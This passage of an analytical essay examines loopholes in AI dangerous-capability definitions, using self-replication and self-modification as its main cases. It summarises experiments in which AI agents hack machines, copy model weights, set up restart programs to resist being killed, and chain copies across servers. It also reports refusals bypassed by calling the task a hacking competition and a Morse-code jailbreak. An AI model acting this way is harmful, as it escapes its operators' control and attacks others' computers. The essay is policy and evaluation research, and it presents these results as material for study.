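# Trivial satisfiers and loopholes in definitions of dangerous AI capabilities

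## What a dangerous-capability definition does and the two ways it fails

A dangerous-capability definition identifies AI systems that can do a particular harmful or hard-to-control thing, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, copying themselves onto other computers, or doing AI research without people. AI companies put these definitions in their safety policies, and legislators have begun to require them. When a system meets the definition, its developer takes on duties such as tighter security, limits on who may use the system, and sometimes a halt. These duties don't apply to a system that falls outside the definition, even if it is dangerous.

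The criterion is the wording that decides which systems count. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which duties begin. A frontier safety policy is the company document that ties thresholds to safeguards ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day). Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

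A criterion for dangerous capabilities can fail in two ways. It can include a simple or harmless system, called a trivial satisfier, or exclude a dangerous one, called an escaping system.

### From a feared harm to a decision

A dangerous-capability criterion connects a feared harm to a decision about releasing an AI system. Suppose people fear a system that spreads across the internet until nobody can switch it off. They call the worrying ability "self-replication", and a drafter writes the criterion, a sentence stating which systems have it. Testers turn that sentence into tasks and score a system on them. Someone with authority then uses the score to decide whether to release the system.

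Social scientists have worked with the middle of this chain for decades, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly, like ideology or democracy. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies their scheme to AI. The scheme starts from a background concept, the loose set of meanings a word has. Researchers narrow these meanings to an explicit definition, which has to connect the concept to something observable. They then use the definition to build instruments (tasks, scoring rules, instructions for graders), and use the instruments to produce measurements.

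A safety policy links a capability definition to the harm that motivates it and the decision that follows from it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. Analysts write out plausible ways someone could use a model to do severe harm. They set a capability threshold at which each one becomes feasible, map that threshold to a score on a set of tasks, and prepare safeguards for when a model reaches that score.

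Developers need the definition to plan, since some safeguards take years to build, and evaluators need it to know what to test for. Legislators also rely on it. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds for potentially catastrophic capabilities, and to comply with it. If a dispute over compliance reached a court, the judge might have to interpret a sentence that the company's staff may have written for engineers.

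### If-then commitments

Most of these criteria were first written as part of an if-then commitment, which says that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must delay the model until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it with an extended example about weapons in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

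The if-then commitment applies if a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

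To find out whether the "if" has come true, testers would ideally give talented amateurs a laboratory and the model, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that lacked the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute or, at a further remove, written questions about biology. Written questions are cheap, and most evaluators were using them in 2024. They are a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the capability itself.

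Much of the appeal of an if-then commitment is political. People who expect the capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same commitment, because the first group expects safeguards soon and the second expects to pay for little beyond testing. But the commitment then depends almost entirely on the words after "if", and the two groups may turn out to have read those words differently.

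The "then" part of these policies has since loosened, at least at Anthropic, which published an early one in September 2023. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) separated what it would do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The "if" part remains, and the main table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still opens with a column of capability thresholds.

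### Why drafters describe what a system does

Almost all of these thresholds are functional criteria, which describe what a system does rather than how engineers built it or how large it is. A technical criterion would be far easier to check. For instance, anyone with the records can add up the computing power used to train a model without arguing about what "meaningfully" means.

Definitions based on size can miss dangerous systems because harm comes from what a system does, and the relationship between size and ability keeps changing. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which reportedly beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several benchmarks after a training run costing about $5.6 million. A definition that covered only models with large training budgets would have missed it. Definitions based on a system's form also become outdated.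 Anthropic recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy, but less than three years later they were browsing the web, running code and operating computers.

Functional wording also has a drawback. Because it is ordinary language, readers use context to add conditions that it doesn't state. In a document about advanced AI, "creates a copy of itself" sounds alarming because the reader pictures something clever doing the copying, even though the wording doesn't require cleverness.

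### Models, scaffolds and the word "can"

Strictly, a model is a trained network that takes an input and returns an output, usually text. It cannot rent a server or copy a file by itself. To do such things it needs a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and repeated turns. A criterion about what "a model" can do therefore leaves a gap, because a better scaffold may change the answer without any change to the model.

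The word "can" is also ambiguous. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Testers see only how the system performs, and have to infer from that whether it has the capability. Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out a model's full ability, makes a capable model look incapable. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns that a model may also look more capable than it is, by passing a test with solutions to similar tasks recited from its training data.

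*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives an example of how easily testers miss harmful behavior. One system consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, and nobody discovered this until after its release.

A system's capabilities are what it can do if it tries, while its propensities are what it tends to do unasked. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that certain capabilities would let a system behave uncontrollably, and that its propensities indicate whether it would use them that way. They focus on capabilities, partly because there is little research on propensities, and acknowledge that the two are sometimes hard to distinguish.

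Company thresholds mostly concern capability, so a system that has never hurt anyone may still be dangerous. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, treats dangerous capability as a potential, since actual harm also depends on the setting, the user's intent and any filters on the output. A "harmless" system here means one that could not cause the feared harm even if it or its user tried.

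### Four outcomes

Take "creates a copy of itself" as the whole criterion. Any system is either dangerous or harmless, and either meets those words or doesn't.

| | Meets "creates a copy of itself" | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous system** | Correct alarm: an agent copies its weights to servers it has broken into and restarts itself there | Escaping system: an agent rents computers and runs many sessions of a hosted model, copying no file |
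| **Harmless system** | Trivial satisfier: a three-line script copies its own file | Correct silence: a spelling checker |

The script finds its own file on the disk and copies it under a new name. A student could write the script in the first week of a programming course.

The agent in the top right corner uses a model that stays on a provider's machines. The agent opens accounts, pays for computers, and starts a hundred sessions, each with the same instructions and notes. Closing one session leaves the other ninety-nine running. Whether the agent has created a copy of itself depends on whether "itself" means the weights, the running program, or the instructions and the goal. A developer who wanted to avoid the duties could reasonably argue that it has not.

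Limiting a policy to AI systems would exclude the script, but an AI system can meet the definition just as trivially. A small, old, freely downloadable language model that is about as dangerous as the script would meet it if someone gave the model access to a command line and told it to copy the folder that holds its weights.

Drafters sometimes intend a criterion to cover low-risk systems. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a buffer, with safeguards starting when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near, before it has clearly arrived. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but still found it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because such a threshold is meant to be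 crossed before the risk is high. A buffer's false alarms are justified because it catches systems that are approaching the dangerous capability, a reason that doesn't apply to the file-copying script.

### What each error costs

A false alarm first wastes money and staff time. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the later effects are worse. When a safeguard seems unreasonable to the people carrying it out, he says, they try to meet its wording rather than its purpose, and resentment spreads to safety rules in general. He also thinks a company that stopped alone, on evidence that convinced few outsiders, would mostly seem to be "crying wolf".

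Loose wording also makes an alarm less convincing. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a trigger that someone might have written in 2020: pause if AI "exhibits what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". The post says that models have now done this, or nearly, and concludes that companies should pause. Another reader could conclude that the trigger was too loose, because "looks like" covers staged laboratory demonstrations as well as real deception or misalignment. The wording doesn't settle which conclusion is right, so the alarm won't persuade anyone who wasn't already worried.

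When a definition misses a dangerous system, the safeguards never start. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of a sudden jump in attackers' ability to find software flaws, which could leave critical systems more fragile while the people deciding on a model's release believed that the ability was absent. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe loss-of-control scenarios, incidents after release may be impossible to detect, trace or recover from. A company hears about every false alarm from its engineers and customers but may never hear about a miss, so a drafter who learns only from complaints will probably keep narrowing the criteria.

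A false alarm burdens the developer, while a miss mostly harms the public, and the developer is usually the one interpreting the criterion. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" under Anthropic's earlier policy to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, lists this incentive among the reasons for the policy's rewrite. Drafters should therefore assume that the first person to interpret a vague phrase will have a stake in the result.

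### A bad definition or a bad test

Wallach and colleagues distinguish whether a definition captures what we care about from whether the test measures what the definition describes. People often confuse these two questions, and they tend to blame the test when a criterion gives a silly result.

If the criterion is "creates a copy of itself", a flawless test will always flag a script that copies itself, so better testing only makes the wrong answer more reliable. A criterion much closer to the fear is whether a system can keep itself running on outside computers while its operators try to remove it. That definition is sound, but fifty multiple-choice questions on server administration would be a bad test of it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) finds the same fault in automated driving, where companies may count disengagements accurately without measuring whether the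 car drives safely.

British government guidance, which Pistillo quotes, asks for thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a system had met one. This is a good requirement, and many policies fail it because observers can reasonably disagree over a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance". But specificity is not enough, because a harmless system can clearly meet a specific threshold. For example, observers would all agree that a simple script that copies itself meets a threshold defined only as self-replication.

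In practice the two faults are hard to separate. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) points out that vague thresholds do little damage while models fail easy tests, because a model that fails them is far from the threshold on almost any reading. Once models pass, it matters how the threshold is read. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high, and an extensive laboratory trial left the matter ambiguous. Anthropic attributes this to the immature science of evaluation. That is surely part of the reason, but a threshold that depends on whether a model "significantly" helps someone would leave room for argument even after a perfect trial.

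### The order of work

It makes sense to check a definition's wording before its test, because checking the wording takes very little effort. The first step is to look for the simplest system that meets the definition. If a script qualifies, no amount of testing will fix the definition. The second step is to look for a system that would cause the feared harm without meeting the definition. The last step is to ask whether the test measures what the definition describes.

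A redrafted definition needs testing again, starting from the simplest system, because repairs have side effects. For example, a drafter might add a qualifier, a phrase that narrows the criterion, so that it reads "creates a copy of itself without human intervention". A script that copies itself still meets this criterion if a timer starts it every night, but an agent that copies its weights from server to server no longer meets it if a human accomplice pays for the servers.

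## Self-replication: from copying a file to spreading unaided

A script that copies its own file meets the criterion "creates a copy of itself". Mathematicians ran into a similar problem decades before anyone worried about AI copying itself. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to reproduce. The researchers who took up his question kept finding things that reproduced without doing anything interesting, and they tried several ways of excluding them. Someone drafting a replication criterion today will probably think of the same fixes.

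### Trivial copies in cellular automata

These researchers worked with cellular automata, which are grids of cells, each in one of a few states. At every time step, all the cells change together according to one rule, and each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its neighbors.

Suppose each cell in a grid is either on or off, and a rule turns a cell on whenever one of its neighbors is on. A single "on" cell then grows steadily into a larger patch. If reproducing means producing more of the same, that cell has reproduced. Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, describes a similar rule under which one "on" cell soon turns into five separate ones. He denies that the cell reproduced itself, because the copies were produced entirely by the rule, which he calls the "physics" of the grid.

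A more precise definition doesn't help if it only counts copies. In 1962 E. F. Moore proposed that a pattern replicates itself if, for any number you choose, at least that many copies eventually exist at the same time. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, point out that some cellular automaton rules copy any pattern, and that growing crystals meet a physical version of Moore's criterion. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, give the example of red dye, which spreads its color through water but is not considered an organism.

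Von Neumann designed a universal constructor, a pattern in a grid of cells with 29 possible states each. It reads a description from a tape and builds whatever the tape describes. When the tape describes the constructor itself, it builds a second constructor, copies the tape and attaches the copy to the new constructor. A definition that counted only universal constructors as self-reproducing would exclude the dye, the crystals and the lone cell.

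Accounts differ on who imposed that requirement. Langton writes that people had "generally" demanded it. *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009) attributes a similar demand to Arthur Burks, who completed von Neumann's work after his death and wanted a replicator to also be a general-purpose computer. According to Sayama and Nehaniv, von Neumann himself required instead that the machine be able to pass on mutations to its offspring. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, gives the same account.

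Langton objected that universal construction excludes too much. Nobody has shown that any living thing can do it, and the first self-copying molecules almost certainly couldn't, so the requirement excludes everything that reproduces in nature along with the trivial cases. He proposed a weaker condition. The parent must actively direct the copying and use its stored information both as instructions to carry out and as data to copy into the offspring, as living cells do with DNA.

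To show that something simple could meet this condition, Langton built a loop that fits in a rectangle of 10 by 15 cells. Eight instructions circulate inside it. Each time they go round, they add one side and one corner to an arm growing out of the loop, and after four rounds the arm closes into a new loop. The exact copy is complete after 151 time steps.

Sayama and Nehaniv describe how other researchers then tried to simplify the loop while still meeting Langton's criterion, removing parts until it was hard to call the result any less trivial than the cases he had wanted to exclude. Some instead added computing power that the loops never used to reproduce. Langton's criterion also excluded a reasonable case, a machine that reproduces by scanning its own body rather than using a stored description. None of these researchers had a financial reason to want a system to meet or fail the criterion,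 as an AI company might.

### How much of the work the system does

*A Universal Framework* treats self-replication as a matter of degree that depends on the surroundings, rather than as a yes-or-no property. It compares how common a thing becomes when one is already present with how common it becomes when none is. Snowshoe hares, for example, replicate well in a northern forest, poorly in a desert, and not at all in deep space. This measure doesn't rule out trivial replicators, such as an object placed in a factory that duplicates whatever is put into it, though they may score very low.

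*Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) uses a different scale, based on how much of its own construction the replicator does. An organism that takes in raw materials and makes its own parts has a high "degree of self replication", while a robot that joins finished modules has a low one, especially if a module contains a microprocessor, because a factory has already done the hardest part.

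To place an AI replication experiment on this scale, it helps to know what the experimenters supplied. The file-copying script would score close to zero, since the operating system does the copying. Experimenters might give an AI agent a password, a suitable computer, the model's files, and a script that starts the model. Success with fewer of these is stronger evidence that the agent could spread unaided.

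But a replicator that does little of the copying itself can still be dangerous. *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) puts biological viruses and computer viruses in the same class as crystals, because all three depend on their surroundings to copy them. That classification makes sense for explaining how life began, but a safety rule that exempted the whole class as "trivial" would exempt dangerous viruses such as influenza.

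A system's general ability doesn't reliably show that it can replicate, either. Cotler and colleagues constructed an automaton that can run any computation but cannot support non-trivial self-replication. Its computing elements mark the cells they cross and halt when they reach another element's marks, so they can't pass information to one another. Cotler and colleagues count replication as non-trivial only if the copies can multiply without limit and each copy is active, repeating the original's behavior over time. Some AI researchers similarly require that the copy run.

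### Cohen's computer virus

The computer scientist Fred Cohen (1987) defined a computer virus as any program that infects others by altering them to contain "a possibly evolved copy of itself". Each infected program can infect others, so the infection grows.

Cohen's definition doesn't mention damage, secrecy or lack of permission, and an ordinary file-copying utility can meet it. If someone tells the utility to overwrite another program with itself, that program becomes a copy of the utility and could do the same to others. Nobody would call the utility a virus, because a person has to order each copy, but the definition doesn't require a virus to copy itself unprompted. It does exclude some programs that people worry about, such as worms that travel between computers as standalone programs without modifying any others.

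A virus can also spread without breaking into anything because, as Cohen explains, it uses the permissions of whoever runs an infected program. A drafter who required hacking to make a replication criterion more serious would miss viruses of this kind.

### The Fudan experiment

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether language models could copy themselves in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They counted a system as self-replicating if it "autonomously creates a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functionality, on a device it has access to.

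The experiment used 32 models whose weights anyone can download. Each had the same scaffold, which let the model type commands on a computer and prompted it to plan three steps ahead. The system ran inside a container, which works like a lightweight virtual machine, and had to copy itself into another container. The four milestones were passing a login check for the target container, transferring the system's code and weights, installing and starting the model there, and starting the agent program that surrounds the model.

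The system received an instruction to replicate itself, along with the address and passkey for the login check, but no procedure. Large models had two hours and smaller ones 40 minutes. A trial succeeded if the model and the agent program were running in the new container and the agent answered a greeting.

Each of the 32 systems had ten trials, and 11 succeeded at least once (nine, according to other passages of the paper). Pan and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 10% to 70% as models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers usually counted to measure a model's size. The trend is uneven, since one model with about 14 billion parameters succeeded in 30% of its trials, and one with 32 billion reached 70%, as high as the 123-billion model. Ten trials also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible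 with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

Systems with more generally capable models also tended to succeed more often. Every system that replicated used a model that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a broad public benchmark. The correlation between benchmark score and success rate was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

The successful systems had to do some troubleshooting. The researchers had deliberately left necessary software off the list of requirements, so the systems had to identify what was missing. One system had trouble starting its own model. It tried a command that the computer couldn't find, fixed that, tried the wrong file twice, read the scripts to see why it had failed, and searched the disk until it found the right file. When the researchers filled the target's disk or occupied the connections the model needed, a system deleted files and shut down other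 programs to make room.

In another variation, the researchers didn't mention replication in the instruction. They asked the system to keep itself operating through an upgrade that, according to a file on the machine, would permanently shut it down. The system copied itself to another machine. That shows some initiative, but it would be a stretch to call the copying spontaneous, because the researchers had asked the system to stay in operation.

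### Is this more than a worm?

An obvious objection to the Fudan result is that worms have copied themselves between computers for decades. Another is that the experiment looks easy. The systems already had a way into the target, and installing software and starting a server are routine tasks for anyone who manages computers. The setup supports this second objection, since the passkey was in the prompt, the scripts that start the model were in a folder on the disk, and both containers ran on the same physical server. The researchers supplied almost all the parts, and the systems assembled them and made some repairs.

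Pan and colleagues answer some of this when they explain their definition. The replica must run and accept instructions, so copying files isn't enough. It must keep running if someone shuts down the original, and it must have the same abilities as the original, so it could replicate again. In earlier tests, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR asked models to install a different, smaller model, which could not have copied itself. As for the passkey, Pan and colleagues treat acquiring resources as a separate ability and note that people already give agents access to other devices, or leave passwords where an agent might read them.

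These conditions exclude a script whose copy sits unused on a disk. But they don't exclude worms, because a worm's copies also run, stand alone and replicate again. Only the words "AI system" exclude worms from the Fudan definition, and a harmless AI system can meet the rest of it. For example, suppose an email spam filter runs on rented computers. When more mail arrives, its control software automatically starts another copy of the filter on another machine, and that copy keeps working if the first one crashes. The copy is running, separate and functionally identical, and no person took part, so the filter has self-replicated under this definition if the control software counts as part of the system.

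The test was also weaker than the definition. The result is alarming because a replica might be able to replicate again, but in the main trials the researchers only checked that it answered a greeting. A complete copy probably could have repeated the process, since it had the same files, but nobody tried this in those trials.

### Gaining resources and adapting

METR had proposed a more demanding definition in July 2023, for a capability it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". Pan and colleagues quote the definition as the capacity to "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges" in the wild. METR described four steps: the agent makes money, for example through freelance work or crime; uses money or other resources to obtain computing power; installs itself on new machines and improves itself; and recognizes when a strategy is failing and adopts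 another.

The spam filter doesn't meet this definition, because its owner pays to run it. The Fudan trials don't show that any of the 11 systems met it either. The requirement to gain resources would not by itself exclude every worm, since criminals can write one that takes over computers and uses them to mine cryptocurrency. But the requirement to adapt excludes most such worms. An ordinary worm stops spreading once defenders fix the flaw it depends on, whereas an adaptable agent, which is much closer to what people fear, would look for another flaw.

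The extra conditions also make the definition miss more dangerous systems. An agent with a rich backer could be dangerous without earning money. An agent that spreads and changes tactics well could be very hard to stop, yet fail a strict reading of the third step because it can't improve itself. METR avoided one such gap by not requiring the agent to steal its own weights or escape from its developer. Many models' weights are already public, so an agent built on one of them has nothing to steal.

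METR's first tests were less demanding than its definition. Of the 12 tasks, the closest to replication was setting up GPT-J, an older open model, on a rented server using an account the testers provided.

In 2024 METR published its "rogue replication" threat model, an account of how agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown could cause harm. Pan and colleagues quote METR's reasoning that misbehaving agents can do only limited damage while people can easily catch them and switch them off, and that replication removes this limit. On this view, whether anyone can get rid of the copies matters more than how many there are.

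"Evades shutdown" would need careful wording too. In one Fudan run, the researchers told the agent to prevent its process from being killed. The agent set up a standard background program that restarts other programs when they stop, and when the researchers killed the agent, this program immediately restarted it. Administrators use such tools to restart ordinary websites after a crash, so those websites resist shutdown in the same weak sense.

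### Testing the skills separately

Testers can't safely let an agent try to earn money through crime and spread across the internet. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, therefore breaks replication into separate skills. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists RepliBench's four areas as obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing the model on new computers, and persisting there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks.

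Those scores count a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so they overstate how reliably a model succeeds. A model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time. If replication took four such steps, with one try at each, the model would get through all four less than once in 40,000 attempts. The real odds could be much better, because an agent can often retry a failed step and a model that is good at one step is probably good at the others, but they can't be calculated from the separate scores. Such scores are more useful for ruling replication out, since a model that always fails one necessary step cannot complete the process.

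Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In that report, measured replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations.

Air and colleagues report that Zhang, Yu, Guo and Shao found in 2025 that over half of the models tested with access to a Kubernetes cluster attempted to replicate under operational pressure. Kubernetes is software for running copies of programs across many machines, and adding copies when demand rises is one of its normal uses. Anyone counting attempts therefore needs to separate copies that the operators would have wanted, like those of the spam filter, from copies that they would not have wanted.

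### Palisade's end-to-end runs

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the steps that earlier researchers had tested separately. By the time they published in May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped using replication as a threshold that triggers safeguards.

In each run an agent had to break into another machine through a flaw in a web application, find login details there, copy a model and its scaffold across, and start them. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Air and colleagues carried out more than 1,000 runs, varying the prompt's wording, the type of flaw and the setup.

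Newer models did much better. Excluding runs where the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts. Opus 4.5 reached 16% that November, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4, from March 2026, succeeded in 33% of attempts. The best open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, also reached 33%. Models have continued to improve since March 2026, so the newest ones would probably succeed more often.

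The Claude and GPT models improved mostly at moving a very large model to another computer and getting it to work, which is where the earlier ones failed. They improved less at hacking, because all six gained full control of the target in at least nine out of ten runs that they didn't refuse, and Opus 4 did so every time. GPT-5 transferred the weights in 20 runs but never managed to start the model. The rise from 6% to 81% is therefore mostly evidence that Claude got better at setting up AI software.

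Air and colleagues acknowledge that the break-ins were easy. They built each target with one simple flaw and none of the defenses a company would normally have, such as intrusion detection or limits on repeated requests. Each application also contained login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do. They named the target in the prompt and instructed the agent to break in and set up the copy. The target had the specialized chips needed to run a large model and enough disk space for its files, about 119 gigabytes for the largest model. Few computers reachable from the internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable ones would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

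They also tested whether a copy could make another copy, which the main Fudan trials had left open. In one setup, they saved the state of a successful copy and used it to attack the next target. Qwen3.5-122B, the largest open model in the study, succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. Each step began from a saved success, so these rates don't measure how often a chain would finish without help. Multiplying them gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing all three steps.

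Air and colleagues completed one unassisted chain of self-replication, using the smaller Qwen3.6-27B and four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started the agent with a single prompt. It broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. Each target had a different flaw. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

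This answers the complaint that a replica might not be able to replicate again. It doesn't show that the agent could find its own way through the internet, because the researchers had chosen the machines and arranged for each copy to find the next target under the same name. Nobody tried to remove the copies while they were spreading, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they could evade shutdown, which was METR's worry.

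### Counting refusals

Air and colleagues left refusals out of their main success rates but published the number for each model. Counting the refused runs changes some of the comparisons.

| Model | Working copies | Rate without refusals | Rate in all runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6% (of 36) | 6% (of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 16% (of 37) | 14% (of 43) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% (of 36) | 72.5% (of 40) |
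| GPT-5 | 0 | 0% (of 47) | 0% (of 50) |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0% (of 85) | 0% (of 127) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% (of 36) | 15% (of 82) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 19% (of 47) | 7% (of 124) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 | 0% (of 25) | 0% (of 26) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 13% (of 31) | 13% (of 31) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% (of 48) | 27% (of 59) |

Counting refusals as failures cuts GPT-5.4's success rate by more than half, because it refused 46 of its 82 runs. Qwen3.6-27B, which Air and colleagues say matches GPT-5.4, is then well ahead of it. The lead they report for Qwen3.5-122B over Opus 4 shrinks from 19% against 6% to 7% against 6%.

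The rate without refusals is the better guide to capability. A refusal shows that a model wouldn't do something on that occasion, but is little evidence of whether it could. The distinction is especially important for open models, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Air and colleagues found that they could often get past the Qwen models' refusals just by describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

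The rate across all runs is closer to what a person would get by sending these prompts to a hosted model, but it can still understate the risk because people can try again. At GPT-5.4's overall rate of 15%, someone who made five independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The developer might notice the attempts and close the account, but the experiment didn't test this.

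Refusal rates can also depend on small details of a prompt. At the third step of the chain tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused 327 of 421 runs. Air and colleagues attribute the high rate to the target's name, which appeared in the prompt. Counting those refusals lowers the success rate at that step from 6% to about 1.4%, a drop that seems to have more to do with the name than with the model's ability. Evaluators should report both rates, and anyone who bases a threshold on a success rate should specify which one applies.

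### Which "self" has to replicate

Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate, the highest in Palisade's experiment, is the rate at which it set up a working copy of another model, Qwen3.5-122B, on a computer it had broken into. It could not copy itself, because Claude and GPT models run on their developers' computers and an agent using one of them over the internet has no access to its weights. Air and colleagues therefore placed Qwen's weights on the agent's machine and asked the agent to install those. Pan and colleagues had mostly avoided hosted models because a replica that relied on the developer's server would stop working when the developer switched the server off.

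Air and colleagues include the hosted models to estimate what open models will be able to do once they catch up. That is reasonable, but the result isn't evidence that Claude can self-replicate. A criterion worded as "copies itself" would exclude these runs. The owner of the hacked computer probably wouldn't care about the difference, because an AI agent would be running there without permission either way.

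The word "copies" is also ambiguous. In some runs, the agent recognized that the model was publicly available and downloaded the same weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. This produced a complete copy without any weights leaving the original machine. A criterion about a model "transferring its own weights" would miss this, and so would a security system that looked for large outgoing files.

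Some attacks can spread without copying any model weights. In 2024 S. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated a malicious prompt that spreads between applications built on language models. Each application already has a model, so only the text of the prompt replicates. Anthropic has tested whether its models can write a worm that calls a hosted model over the internet for help with each new target. Such a worm can spread quickly, but the hosted model's provider could cut off its access.

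If "itself" in a self-replication criterion means the model's weights, the criterion covers the Qwen chain but misses both the Claude runs and the agent that runs many sessions of a hosted model. If "itself" means the instructions and the goal, the criterion can cover all of these, but it also covers a chain letter with instructions to send it to ten friends.

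## Self-modification and the speed-up of AI research

Many people worry more about a system that improves itself than one that only copies itself, because the improved version may also be better at making improvements. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and fear that it could make AI progress too fast for people to check or control. The obvious criterion for catching it, "modifies itself", is too broad because ordinary software has met it since the 1940s.

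### Ordinary programs that modify themselves

Early computers kept instructions and data in the same memory, so a program could change its own instructions, and programmers relied on this for simple jobs. On EDSAC, a Cambridge computer that began work in 1949, a program that added up a hundred numbers modified itself about a hundred times. After each addition, it increased the address inside its "add" instruction by one so that the instruction pointed to the next number.

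Web browsers contain a more sophisticated example, a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code as the program runs. The compiler records which parts run most often, replaces their code with faster code, and sometimes goes back to the slower code when an assumption behind the faster code turns out to be wrong. Adding "to improve its performance" and "without human intervention" to the criterion wouldn't exclude the compiler.

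Adaptive filters are closer to machine learning. A filter that removes the echo from a phone call uses a list of weights to predict the echo. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published the standard rule for adjusting them in 1960:

new weight = old weight + (step size × error × input)

The error is the difference between the real echo and the predicted one. On an ordinary phone line the filter can apply this rule 8,000 times a second and improve during the call, but it will only ever remove echoes. A spam filter that learns from incoming mail also qualifies. When a user marks a message as junk, the filter raises its counts for the words in that message and sorts later mail differently. If it also learns from its own high-confidence classifications, it can keep updating without a user.

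An AI agent can meet the criterion by taking notes. Suppose an agent writes "run the tests before reporting success" in a memory file, and its scaffold loads that file into the model's context at the start of every session. The agent has changed its own future behavior, probably for the better. But the model's weights have not changed, and anyone can open the file and delete the line.

These examples lack the feedback loop that people fear, because the improvements don't make the program better at improving itself. The maintainers of GCC, a widely used compiler, have it compile its own source code three times. The first pass can produce a faster compiler, but the next two should produce identical files, so the self-improvement stops after one step. The maintainers treat any difference between those files as a sign of a bug.

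### Research systems that improve themselves

Some research systems come closer to a self-improvement loop. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code after proving that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for ordinary software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead used a test to check whether a change helped.

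Zhang and colleagues started with a simple coding agent, a scaffold around a language model whose weights never changed. At each step, their program picked an agent from an archive and gave it a record of tasks it had failed. The agent proposed an improvement and edited its own scaffold. The program then tested the new agent on programming problems and added it to the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

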